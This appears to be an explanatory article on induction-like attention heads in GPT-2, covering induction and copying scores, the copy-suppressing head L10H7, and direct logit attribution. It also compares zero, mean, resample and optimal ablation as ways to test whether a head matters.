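# Induction-like attention heads in GPT-2 that seem unused, and how to test whether a head matters

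## Attention heads, GPT-2 and the induction mechanism

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each is a transformer, a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier points in the text to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue a repetition. When the current word has occurred before, the head attends to whatever followed it that time and raises the model's estimate that the same thing will follow again. Induction heads are one of the best understood mechanisms in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Many heads in GPT-2 attend the way an induction head does, but some of them seem to add very little to the model's predictions, and it takes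 some care to find out whether such a head is really unused.

### Tokens, logits and loss

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are roughly word fragments. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens for the model. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are split, so "tokenized" becomes "token" and "ized". Most tokens include the space in front of them, so "how" after a space and "how" after an asterisk are different tokens, as shown in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* for TransformerLens, a software library for examining the insides of GPT-style models.

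At each position in the text the model predicts the next token. It does this by producing one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect token probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable. According to TransformerLens, a constant in GPT-2 small adds about 1.3 more to the logit for " John" than to the logit for " Mary", whatever the text. On its own, this makes " John" about 3.7 times as likely as " Mary".

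The loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 nats if the model is certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gives that token a probability of one half, and about 10.8 if it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. In the same notebook, GPT-2 small averages 4.18 nats on a short paragraph of software documentation, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 65 each time. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by adjusting its weights to lower the average loss over a large collection of web text.

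### The residual stream

Between input and logits, the model keeps a running vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this vector holds 768 numbers. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Each layer then adds to it twice. First, the attention heads, which are the only components that move information between positions, add what they have read from this and earlier positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple artificial neurons, adds what it computes from that position's vector alone.

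No component overwrites the stream, so its content at any depth is a plain sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector arriving at a given layer, at position $i$, as

$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$ added, for every component $c$ in the layers before. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into logits.

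*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one component adds stays available unless a later component cancels it. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 4 wrote without involving the layers between them. The stream can carry many such messages at once because each head reads from and writes to only a small subspace of it.

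Before each read, GPT-2 applies layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size and makes the arithmetic slightly nonlinear. The formulas below follow Elhage and colleagues in omitting this step, along with constant bias terms. There is some evidence that omitting layer normalization matters little. In *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model, and the loss of the largest rose by only about 0.03. They had to fine-tune the models to do this, however, so the result shows that GPT-2 can work without the step, but not that the step has little effect in the original models.

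### Where a head attends and what it writes

The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none uses another's output, and the sum of their outputs is added to the stream. Each head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which form two pairs with separate functions.

The query-key pair sets where the head attends. For the position the head is updating, $i$, and each position $j$ at or before it, the head computes a score and then applies a softmax over all the available $j$:

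$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ is the key. When they point in similar directions, the score is high and position $j$ gets a large share of the attention. (GPT-2 also divides the scores by a constant, which one can fold into the weights.) For each position $i$, the shares $A_{ij}$ add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still attend somewhere. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, such heads often attend to the first token, where the vector they pick up is small, so they move very little information.

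The output-value pair sets what the head writes:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

$W_V$ compresses the 768 numbers at each source position to 64. The head averages the results, weighted by its attention shares, then uses $W_O$ to expand the average back to 768 numbers and adds them to the stream at position $i$. $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the content only through their product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$.

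Once the attention shares are fixed, the current position has no further influence on what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this in one-layer models. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because it copies the same information from "keep" in both cases.

The same separation matters for induction heads. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine a head's attention pattern, but two heads with identical patterns can write completely different things. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes "anti-induction heads", which attend exactly as induction heads do but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Nobody was sure why these heads exist.

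### The GPT-2 family

The four models share this design and differ in size. The figures for layers, heads per layer and width come from the *Model Selection Guide*, an online guide to choosing models for interpretability work.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Stream width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
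| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Width divided by heads per layer is 64 in every row, so heads in XL have the same internal size as heads in small. The larger models have many more heads. Researchers name a head by layer and number, counting both from zero, so L5H1 is head 1 in layer 5, and the heads in GPT-2 small run from L0H0 to L11H11.

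### How two heads continue a repetition

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer transformers with no MLPs. The mechanism uses two heads. Suppose the text so far is "When Michael Jordan scored, Michael", which has six tokens: "When" at position 1, " Michael" at 2, " Jordan" at 3, " scored" at 4, the comma at 5 and " Michael" again at 6. A good guess for position 7 is " Jordan".

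The first of the two is a previous-token head, which uses only the position vectors to attend from each position to the one just before it. At position 3, it attends to position 2 and copies the identity of the token there into the stream at position 3. The stream at position 3 then encodes, in separate directions, that the current token is " Jordan" and that the previous token was " Michael".

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 6, its query encodes the current token, " Michael". Its keys come from the directions the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 3 encodes the preceding token, also " Michael", and matches the query. The key at position 2, where " Michael" first appears, does not match because the token before it is "When". The head therefore attends from position 6 to position 3. Its output-value part reads the token at position 3, " Jordan", and writes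 a vector at position 6 that raises that token's logit. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, call this a match-and-copy operation.

The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur together in ordinary text, so the model doesn't need to have learned that "Jordan" often follows "Michael".

A single layer can't perform induction. An attention score depends only on the two vectors it compares, and before the first layer the vector at position 3 contains " Jordan" and the number 3, while the one at position 6 contains " Michael" and the number 6. Neither records that " Jordan" came right after " Michael" earlier in the text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point, that the token to be copied and the later occurrence of its predecessor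 share no information at the start. Some head first has to write into position 3 that the previous token was " Michael". Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so the head that matches the two positions must be in a later layer, though not necessarily the next one. A one-layer model can still favour " Jordan" after " Michael" when " Jordan" appeared earlier, but only if training taught it that the two words go together.

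### Composition, and the evidence for the mechanism

When a later head reads what an earlier head wrote, researchers speak of composition. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds by where the earlier output enters. In K-composition it shapes the later head's keys, as in the example above. In Q-composition it shapes the queries, and in V-composition the content that the later head moves. They measure the strength of K-composition from the weights alone:

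$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert}$$

Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ belongs to the later head, $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier one, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the later head's keys are sensitive to the directions the earlier head writes in. For randomly oriented heads, the average of $C^2$ is 1 over the width of the residual stream, which is 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

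Wang computed this for every eligible pair of heads in GPT-2 small. L4H11, a previous-token head, was the strongest K-composition partner for each of the five heads that behave as induction heads on repeated text. This is good support for the two-head account in a full-sized model with MLPs, particularly because the calculation used no text. But as with any weight-based measure, a channel that the weights permit may carry little information in practice.

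The original evidence came from behaviour as well as weights. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of English could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The TransformerLens notebook has a similar demonstration for GPT-2 small. When 50 random tokens are followed by the same 50 again, the model's predictions go from terrible to very good at the halfway point.

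Training experiments also support this. Muşat and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model only to label an item using a list of item-label pairs. They proved that, if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In practice, three of these accounted for the learned solution. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the final item against those retrieved items, and the third outputs the label found. When only these three could change, the mechanism formed just as well and slightly faster. However, training on one task gives a model no incentive to learn anything else, whereas GPT-2's heads were trained on a large amount of varied web text.

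Real induction heads can be more complicated than the six-token example suggests. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software error in their composition diagram. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. This is consistent with matching on more than a single word.

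GPT-2 can also perform induction by a second route, because its residual stream contains position vectors. Nanda describes an early head at position 6 that attends to the earlier " Michael" and copies its position, 2. A later head uses that position in its query, shifts it by one and attends to position 3. This is Q-composition, and it also takes two layers. The finding about L4H11 favours the previous-token route in GPT-2 small, but it doesn't rule out some use of the second route.

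### The puzzle

On this account, a head with the induction pattern should matter wherever text repeats. GPT-2 has many candidates. In GPT-2 small, for example, L5H5 scores extremely high on the induction score in the TransformerLens notebook, which is a head's average attention from the current token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, measured on repeated random tokens. Yet when Wang disabled all five induction heads in GPT-2 small together, the model lost only 60.8% of the improvement it normally shows when a random block repeats. Singh and colleagues found a starker case in a small model they trained. Many of its heads became induction heads, but removing any one except the strongest barely changed the model's accuracy.

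## The induction score and what it leaves out

A head becomes a candidate in this puzzle because of its induction score, a number that depends only on where the head attends. To measure it, a researcher feeds the model a block of $N$ random tokens followed by an exact copy, and records the share of attention $A_{ij}$ that each head gives from position $i$ to position $j$. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the score in a form equivalent to this one:

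$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

Here $k$ runs over every position in the original block except the last. The token at position $k$ appears again at $N+k$, and the token that followed it the first time is at $k+1$. The score is the average share of attention that the head puts on position $k+1$ from position $N+k$. It is 1 for a head that puts all its attention there and 0 for a head that puts none there. With a block of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over every available position would score about 0.014, so a score of 0.4 is roughly 30 times that.

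### A four-token example

For example, the block A B C D and its copy fill positions 1 to 8, and the formula uses positions 5, 6 and 7. The attention shares below are for a hypothetical head.

| Current position | Token | Its earlier copy | Attention to the copy | Token after the copy | Attention to that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | position 1 | 0.10 | B, position 2 | 0.70 |
| 6 | B | position 2 | 0.02 | C, position 3 | 0.90 |
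| 7 | C | position 3 | 0.03 | D, position 4 | 0.80 |

The induction score is the average of the last column, (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.80. The formula skips position 8, the second D, because the token after the first D is the A at position 5, which is part of the copy.

The induction target is $N-1$ positions back, which is 3 here, but it is easy to mistakenly average the column for the earlier copy of the current token, which is $N$ positions back. That error would give this head a score of 0.05 and give high scores to duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traces how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, lists L0H1 and L3H0 as examples. High scores in layer 0 are a good sign of this error, because induction takes two layers. Matching a token to an earlier copy takes only one, since both positions hold the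 same token from the start.

Published descriptions of the score can mislead. The usual behavioural test comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They first wrote that an induction head attends to tokens "preceded by the current token", then in September 2022 changed this to tokens followed by it. Read literally, the original wording was right and the correction is wrong, because in A B … A the head attends from the second A to B, which comes after the first A. In the next sentence of the definition, they correctly say that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) describes the score both as attention to the token the model should generate next and as attention to the current token's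 previous occurrence, which would be a duplicate-token score.

Even with the right offset, a head could score well without matching any tokens. Within one prompt the target is always $N-1$ positions back, so a head that just looked back that far would get a perfect score. High scores at different block lengths rule this out, and L5H5 scores highly on both the 50-token blocks in the TransformerLens notebook and the 128-token blocks that Wang used.

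### Differences between recipes

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because the papers use different test prompts. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times, leaving out the most and least common tokens, and average over 10 examples. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) builds its block from the 100 most common English tokens. The block in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* has 1,000 tokens, so the full prompt has 2,000, about twice GPT-2's limit.

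Because the block is repeated four times, the score also has to combine attention to several earlier targets. By the fourth repeat, each token has three. If the score were a plain average over all of them, even a perfect head could not score above 0.5, because its attention at each position must be divided among them. Olsson and colleagues report a head at 0.94, so they presumably add up the attention to all the earlier targets before averaging.

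The score can also depend on whether the prompt begins with a start-of-sequence token. Olsson and colleagues warn that without one, some heads that match prefixes on real data get anomalously low scores. A plausible reason is that heads often put unneeded attention on the first token, which is part of the random block when there is no start token.

### How many heads pass

Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* applies the score to about 40 open models and displays each model as a heatmap with one cell per head. Nanda has also posed the open problem of why models have so many induction heads and how they specialise. Answering it requires a way to count these heads, and the count depends heavily on how high a head must score to qualify as one.

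There may be no natural cutoff for the induction score. Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum, though with a clear subset of heads far above chance. They also found that the distribution is less sharp in larger models, so the choice of cutoff probably matters most for the larger GPT-2 models. The table applies three common kinds of cutoff. The named heads are the five that Wang found to score highest in each model. Wang did not study XL.

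| Model | Total heads | Five highest-scoring heads | Five heads as a share | Top 2% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | 3.5% | 3 heads | 14 heads |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | L7H2, L9H9, L11H1, L12H1, L18H5 | 1.3% | 8 heads | 38 heads |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | L16H0, L16H9, L17H4, L19H4, L22H17 | 0.7% | 14 heads | 72 heads |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | – | 0.4% | 24 heads | 120 heads |

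Taking the top five heads is a fairly loose criterion in GPT-2 small and a strict one in GPT-2 large. If larger models have more induction heads, disabling the top five removes a smaller share of them in GPT-2 large than in GPT-2 small, so we should expect a smaller effect. A percentage cutoff selects more heads in larger models by construction, so the count can't be evidence that larger models have more induction heads.

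A fixed threshold such as 0.4 avoids both problems, because one has to measure how many heads exceed it. But that count also depends on the block length, the choice of tokens and the treatment of repeated targets, so it means little unless these are reported. Wang ranks heads and gives no count above a threshold, and the heatmaps show scores as colours. XL has at least one well-described candidate, L21H20. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, reported that it seems to be an induction head. When a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeats, almost every token in the repetition attends to the token that followed it in the original.

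Some heads count as induction heads under one cutoff but not another, so whether GPT-2 small has any in layer 9 is partly a matter of definition. L9H6 and L9H9 are outside Wang's top five, but they are in the top 10% for both attention and copying, according to Alexandre Variengien's *Some common confusion about induction heads*. Both are "name movers", heads that copy the right name in the sentences studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

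The cutoff also affects which heads can serve as controls. To check that an effect is specific to induction heads, researchers compare it with the effect of removing random heads, which might include some that score just below the cutoff. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* excludes the top 300 heads by induction score from its random sets. That rule would leave no heads in GPT-2 small, which has only 144, and just 84 in GPT-2 medium.

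### A mechanism and a behaviour with the same name

Variengien argues that much confusion comes from the term "induction head" having two definitions. The first, from Elhage and colleagues, is mechanistic and refers to the two-head circuit described earlier. The second, from Olsson and colleagues, is behavioural. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must do two things:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next.
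- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues switched to the behavioural definition because analysing weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. The induction score measures only prefix matching, which is half of the behavioural definition, and it doesn't test the mechanistic definition at all.

A head that implements the two-head circuit will pass the behavioural test, but so can other heads, because the circuit is only the simplest way to get the behaviour. A head could instead match on several preceding tokens, or use GPT-2's position vectors as described earlier. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) treats the circuit as a minimal hypothesis to test on GPT-2, with prompts such as "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The model assigns a much higher probability to "athan" after this prompt than after "N" alone.

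The circuit does not fully explain how induction heads behave, even in the small models where Elhage and colleagues found it. In another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that his team had replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones in two-layer attention-only transformers. They measured how much of the loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule of attending only to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Literal pattern matching therefore left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

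However, the two definitions tend to agree where researchers can check both. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that prefix-matching scores correlate well with a measure, computed from the weights, of how strongly a head matches the current token against what previous-token heads wrote. Wang's result linking L4H11 to all five top-scoring heads in GPT-2 small also supports this. So it is reasonable to think these five heads use something like the two-head circuit. For a high-scoring head in GPT-2 XL, the score alone is much weaker evidence of how the head works.

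### What random tokens can and cannot show

The test uses random tokens to rule out other explanations for a high score. In ordinary text, a head might attend to " Jordan" because it is a name, or because it is a plausible word to come up soon. Olsson and colleagues wanted to exclude heads that copy plausible words in this way. In a random block, no token is more plausible than another, and almost nothing except the repetition helps with prediction. A high score on several block lengths is therefore good evidence that the head can find the induction target from the repetition alone.

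The induction score is poor evidence about what a head does on other text. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated processing of context on natural text, and "fall back" to induction on random tokens because it is the only useful thing left to do. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that fits this conjecture. It is in a 13-billion-parameter model, scores 0.85 on prefix matching, and also attends to the matching word in another language when the prompt contains a translation. Tests on random tokens could not have revealed the translation behavior. A head like this might seem unused on repeated random blocks and still matter on other text, as a later section discusses.

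The score can also miss heads that depend on context. In a comment under the same post, Variengien describes an unpublished experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant context in one head's input with text from an unrelated document and measured how much the model's loss rose. Some heads were sensitive to this change but had low induction scores. It was unclear whether they were doing a looser kind of induction or something else.

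One looser kind of induction is copying whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), which studies newer models, distinguishes token induction heads, which attend to the next token, from concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a multi-token word. A block of random tokens contains no such words, so a test that uses random tokens will probably miss a head that specialises in copying whole words.

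If the score misses some induction heads, the list of candidate unused heads will be too short. The list will also be misleading if it includes heads that do something else, because readers would expect a head labeled an "induction head" to matter on repeated text.

### The copying score

The induction score does not measure what a head writes to the residual stream. Setting a head's $W_O$ to zero would stop the head from adding anything to the stream, but would not change its induction score.

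The copying score is meant to fill this gap. Olsson and colleagues compute it by running the model on 25 random tokens and converting the head's output directly into logits with the unembedding. They subtract the average logit, set negative values to zero, and calculate the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all tokens in the sample. They then rescale this share so that 1 means the head raises only the attended token's logit and −1 means it raises only the logits of other tokens. Because this procedure discards decreases, a head that lowers the attended token's logit and a head that writes something unrelated both score low, so the score doesn't distinguish well between them.

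Another version uses only the weights. For a head that attends to a single token, the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect on every logit, where $W_E$ is the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_k$, the copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

Positive eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to raise their own logits. The score is 1 for ideal copying and negative for a head that mostly lowers the logits of the tokens it reads. Olsson and colleagues found that the two versions correlate well in small attention-only models.

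Both versions are ratios, so neither measures how much a head contributes. A head could copy perfectly and still write a vector too small to matter. *Interpretability in the Wild* takes size into account by using the dot product between the head's output and the unembedding vector of the correct next token. On repeated random tokens, L5H5 and L6H9 are among the top five heads in GPT-2 small for attention, but the paper places them only among the top 20 by this measure. Some heads with less typical attention patterns evidently contribute more to the correct token.

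### Whether an induction head has to copy

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of an induction head should include copying. Olsson and colleagues and *Interpretability in the Wild* require it, and *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* also holds that an induction head should have a positive copying score. Doan and colleagues argue that a high prefix-matching score is enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, they classify the top 3% of heads on that score (31 of 1,024) as induction heads.

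Their reason is that copying is too common to single out induction heads. They cite *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of the language model OPT-66B. They say it removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first, and the model's total copying capacity fell almost in a straight line from the start. This would mean that nearly all heads copy to a similar degree. However, the study removed heads in order of their importance for a set of tasks, least important first. A straight line then shows only that copying is about as common among unimportant heads as among important ones. This still suggests that copying is widespread, but it doesn't show that heads copy equally well.

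The argument shows that copying is a bad test on its own, but not that one should ignore it in a head that already has the right attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores usually have positive copying scores as well, so dropping the copying test will often make no difference, but it can make a large one. Their translation head has a copying score of only 0.20, while a head in the same model that copies text literally has 0.89. They guess that later layers need to process the translation head's output further.

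When studying heads that seem unused, it makes sense to keep the induction score separate from the copying score. "High-scoring head" then refers to attention alone. A high-scoring head with a low copying score may seem to contribute little only because researchers expected it to raise a logit that it never raises.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

L10H7 in GPT-2 small shows why the direction of a head's output matters. It attends back to an earlier token and makes that token less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains this behavior in unusual detail, using the example "All's fair in love and", which should continue with " war".

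1. Earlier parts of the model predict that a token already in the text will come next. Here they predict " love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position to the earlier " love". Its query reflects what the model is about to predict, and it matches the position where that token occurred.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of " love", which leaves more probability for " war".

The weights support both the second and the third step. When McDougall and colleagues formed a query from a token's unembedding vector, which stands for predicting that token, the best-matching key belonged to the same token in 95.72% of cases. The match was much weaker when they formed the query from the token as an input, so the head does not simply attend to copies of the current token. When the head attends to a token, that token's own logit is among the ten that fall most for 84.70% of the vocabulary.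 Related forms are also suppressed, and attending to " prisons" can lower the logit of " prison" most of all.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, by making two changes to its output on OpenWebText, a public collection of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. First, they kept what the head read from an earlier token only if that token was in the top 5% of those the model was already predicting, and replaced the rest with an average. Second, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token it came from. To compare the result with the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

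$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head replaced by its average}}}$$

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of L10H7's direct effect on the output probabilities. A version of the head that can only suppress copies leaves the predictions 23.1% as far from the original as replacing the head's direct effect with an average does. The 76.9% is not the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copies, and other measures give different figures. The figure is 82% for the average change in loss, but only 45% for the size of that change on each token, regardless of direction. Copy suppression explained more of the head's effect where that effect was largest, accounting for 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most.

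L10H7 is useful to the model on average, although it makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. One benefit is that it lowers a measure of the model's overconfidence, which most other heads raise. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know why training produces such heads. One hypothesis is that they reduce overconfidence. Another is that early heads copy too readily and later ones correct them. A third is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which biases it towards repeating the current token, but this wouldn't explain why similar heads exist in models with separate matrices.

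### Do copy-suppressing heads score highly?

On a repeated random block, copy suppression should produce the attention pattern of an induction head. By layer 10, the induction heads in layers 5 to 7 have already raised the logit of the token that followed the current one last time. L10H7 would then attend to the earlier occurrence of that token, which is the induction target, and lower its logit. It would find this position by matching on the model's prediction, whereas an induction head matches on the preceding token. Because copy suppression depends on other heads having made the prediction first, it can contribute to self-repair, which a later section covers.

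McDougall and colleagues tested this connection across several families of models. They compared how strongly each head suppresses the correct token on repeated random sequences with how strongly it suppresses the correct name in sentences about two people. Among heads that do both, including L10H7, the two effects were strongly correlated, which suggests that one mechanism causes both. GPT-2 small has a second copy-suppressing head, L11H10. *Interpretability in the Wild* also found that heads of this type push against the correct next token on repeated random tokens.

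These results all concern what the heads write, but an induction score has to come from attention. Neither L10H7 nor L11H10 is among the five highest-scoring heads in Wang's ranking, and lowering the repeated token's logit doesn't establish how strongly they attend to the induction target. Calling them high-scoring would therefore be premature, even though we would expect an induction-like attention pattern from the mechanism. If either passes a given cutoff, a set of "induction heads" chosen by attention alone would include some heads that raise the repeated token's logit and some that lower it. Removing the whole set would then measure only their net effect.

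## What it means for a head to matter, and how interventions measure it

The induction and copying scores describe a head without changing the model. To find out whether the model uses the head, one has to change the head's output and measure the effect on the model's output. "GPT-2 uses L5H5" is therefore a causal claim, but it is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs the model gets, which output is measured, and what replaces the head's output. A complete claim would be that, on repeated blocks of 128 random tokens, replacing L5H5's output with its average raises the loss on the second block by a stated number of nats.

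In symbols, let $D$ be the distribution of inputs, $m$ a measure of performance, $h$ what the head writes and $\tilde h$ the replacement. Then

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, m(x;\, h) - m(x;\, \tilde h)\,\big]$$

The effect is positive if the head helps and negative if it hurts. Changing any of the three choices can change the conclusion. For example, L10H7 should look harmful on repeated random blocks, although it is useful on average on web text. A head can also look important or idle depending on whether its output is replaced with zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

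### Direct and total effects

A head can affect the output in two ways. Its output goes straight into the final sum that the unembedding reads, and it also changes what later heads and MLPs compute. Let $f(a, b)$ be the logit of the correct token when the head writes $a$ but all later components behave as if it had written $b$. Then

$$\text{total} = f(h,h) - f(\tilde h, \tilde h)$$

$$\text{direct} = f(h,h) - f(\tilde h, h), \qquad \text{indirect} = f(\tilde h, h) - f(\tilde h, \tilde h)$$

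The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Ordinary ablation recomputes everything after the head, so it measures the total.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct token's logit, but removing it makes later heads add 2 more. The direct effect is 3, the indirect effect is −2 and the total effect is 1. A previous-token head might have a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 4, because it only supplies what an induction head matches on. A small total effect may therefore mean that the head writes nothing useful, or that later components make up for its loss (self-repair, which has its own section). Measuring the direct effect as well helps distinguish these cases.

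### Direct logit attribution

The usual estimate of the direct effect needs only one undisturbed run of the model. It works because the residual stream is a sum, which makes the final logits nearly a sum too. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* applies it to GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which should continue with " Mary".

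1. Run the model and record what each component wrote to the stream at the last position.
2. Subtract the unembedding vector of " John" from that of " Mary". The result, $u$, is the direction in the stream that favours " Mary" over " John".
3. Record the number $\sigma$ by which the final layer normalization divided the stream in this run.
4. For each component $c$, compute its contribution to the logit difference:

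$$\text{contribution}_c = \frac{u \cdot \Delta_c}{\sigma}$$

Across eight such prompts, the average logit difference is 3.552. Projecting the final residual stream gives the same value, so the decomposition accounts for the full difference. Each pair of names appears in both orders, which cancels any constant preference for one name. L9H6 and L9H9 contribute most of the positive part. L10H7 and L11H10, the two copy-suppressing heads, have large negative contributions. On repeated random tokens, there is no obvious wrong answer whose logit to subtract, so one can compare the correct token's logit with the average logit instead.

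The third step only approximates what would happen without the head. Removing a head changes the scale $\sigma$, which depends on the whole stream, but the calculation keeps $\sigma$ fixed. Suppose the stream's dot product with $u$ is 50, of which the head supplies 20, and $\sigma$ is 10. The logit difference is 5 and the head's contribution is 2. If removing the head also lowered $\sigma$ to 9, the remaining 30 would give a logit difference of 3.33, so the real drop would be 1.67. The error should be smaller for most heads, because one head is a small part of the stream.

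More seriously, direct logit attribution covers only the last step of the computation. A previous-token head therefore scores near zero, even if the induction heads depend on it heavily. The method also does not show where a head's information came from. According to TransformerLens, a head that attends to a full stop may be moving a summary of the sentence that earlier layers stored there.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

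To measure the total effect, one has to put something in the head's place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options:

- Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, drawn at random.
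- Optimal ablation, which they introduce, replaces it with whichever constant vector does the least damage.

None of these replacements contains information about the current input, so all four delete the head's contribution. They can also do a second kind of damage, which Li and Janson call spoofing, by leading later components to treat the input as a different one or by putting them in a state that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the head was contributing.

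A small example shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose a model chooses between tokens X and Y, each correct half the time. X's logit is 2 above Y's when X is correct and 2 below when Y is correct, which gives an average loss of 0.13 nats. Now consider two hypothetical versions of this model:

- In the first, the head always adds 3 to the difference. The other components supply −1 when X is correct and −5 when Y is correct.
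- In the second, the head adds 5 when X is correct and 1 when Y is correct. The other components always supply −3.

The first head carries no information about the answer, while the second carries all of it.

| Replacement | Rise in loss, constant head | Rise in loss, informative head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.53 | 1.42 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.57 |
| Resample | 0 | 1.00 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0.57 |

Zeroing the constant head leaves differences of −1 and −5, so the model always picks Y. Its loss rises by 0.53 nats, almost as much as the 0.57 rise from removing all the informative head's information about the answer. The model depends on the constant 3, but a fixed bias could supply it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the general case by splitting a head's output into an average and a variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. *How Much Do Circuits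 Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero has no special status inside the model, so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

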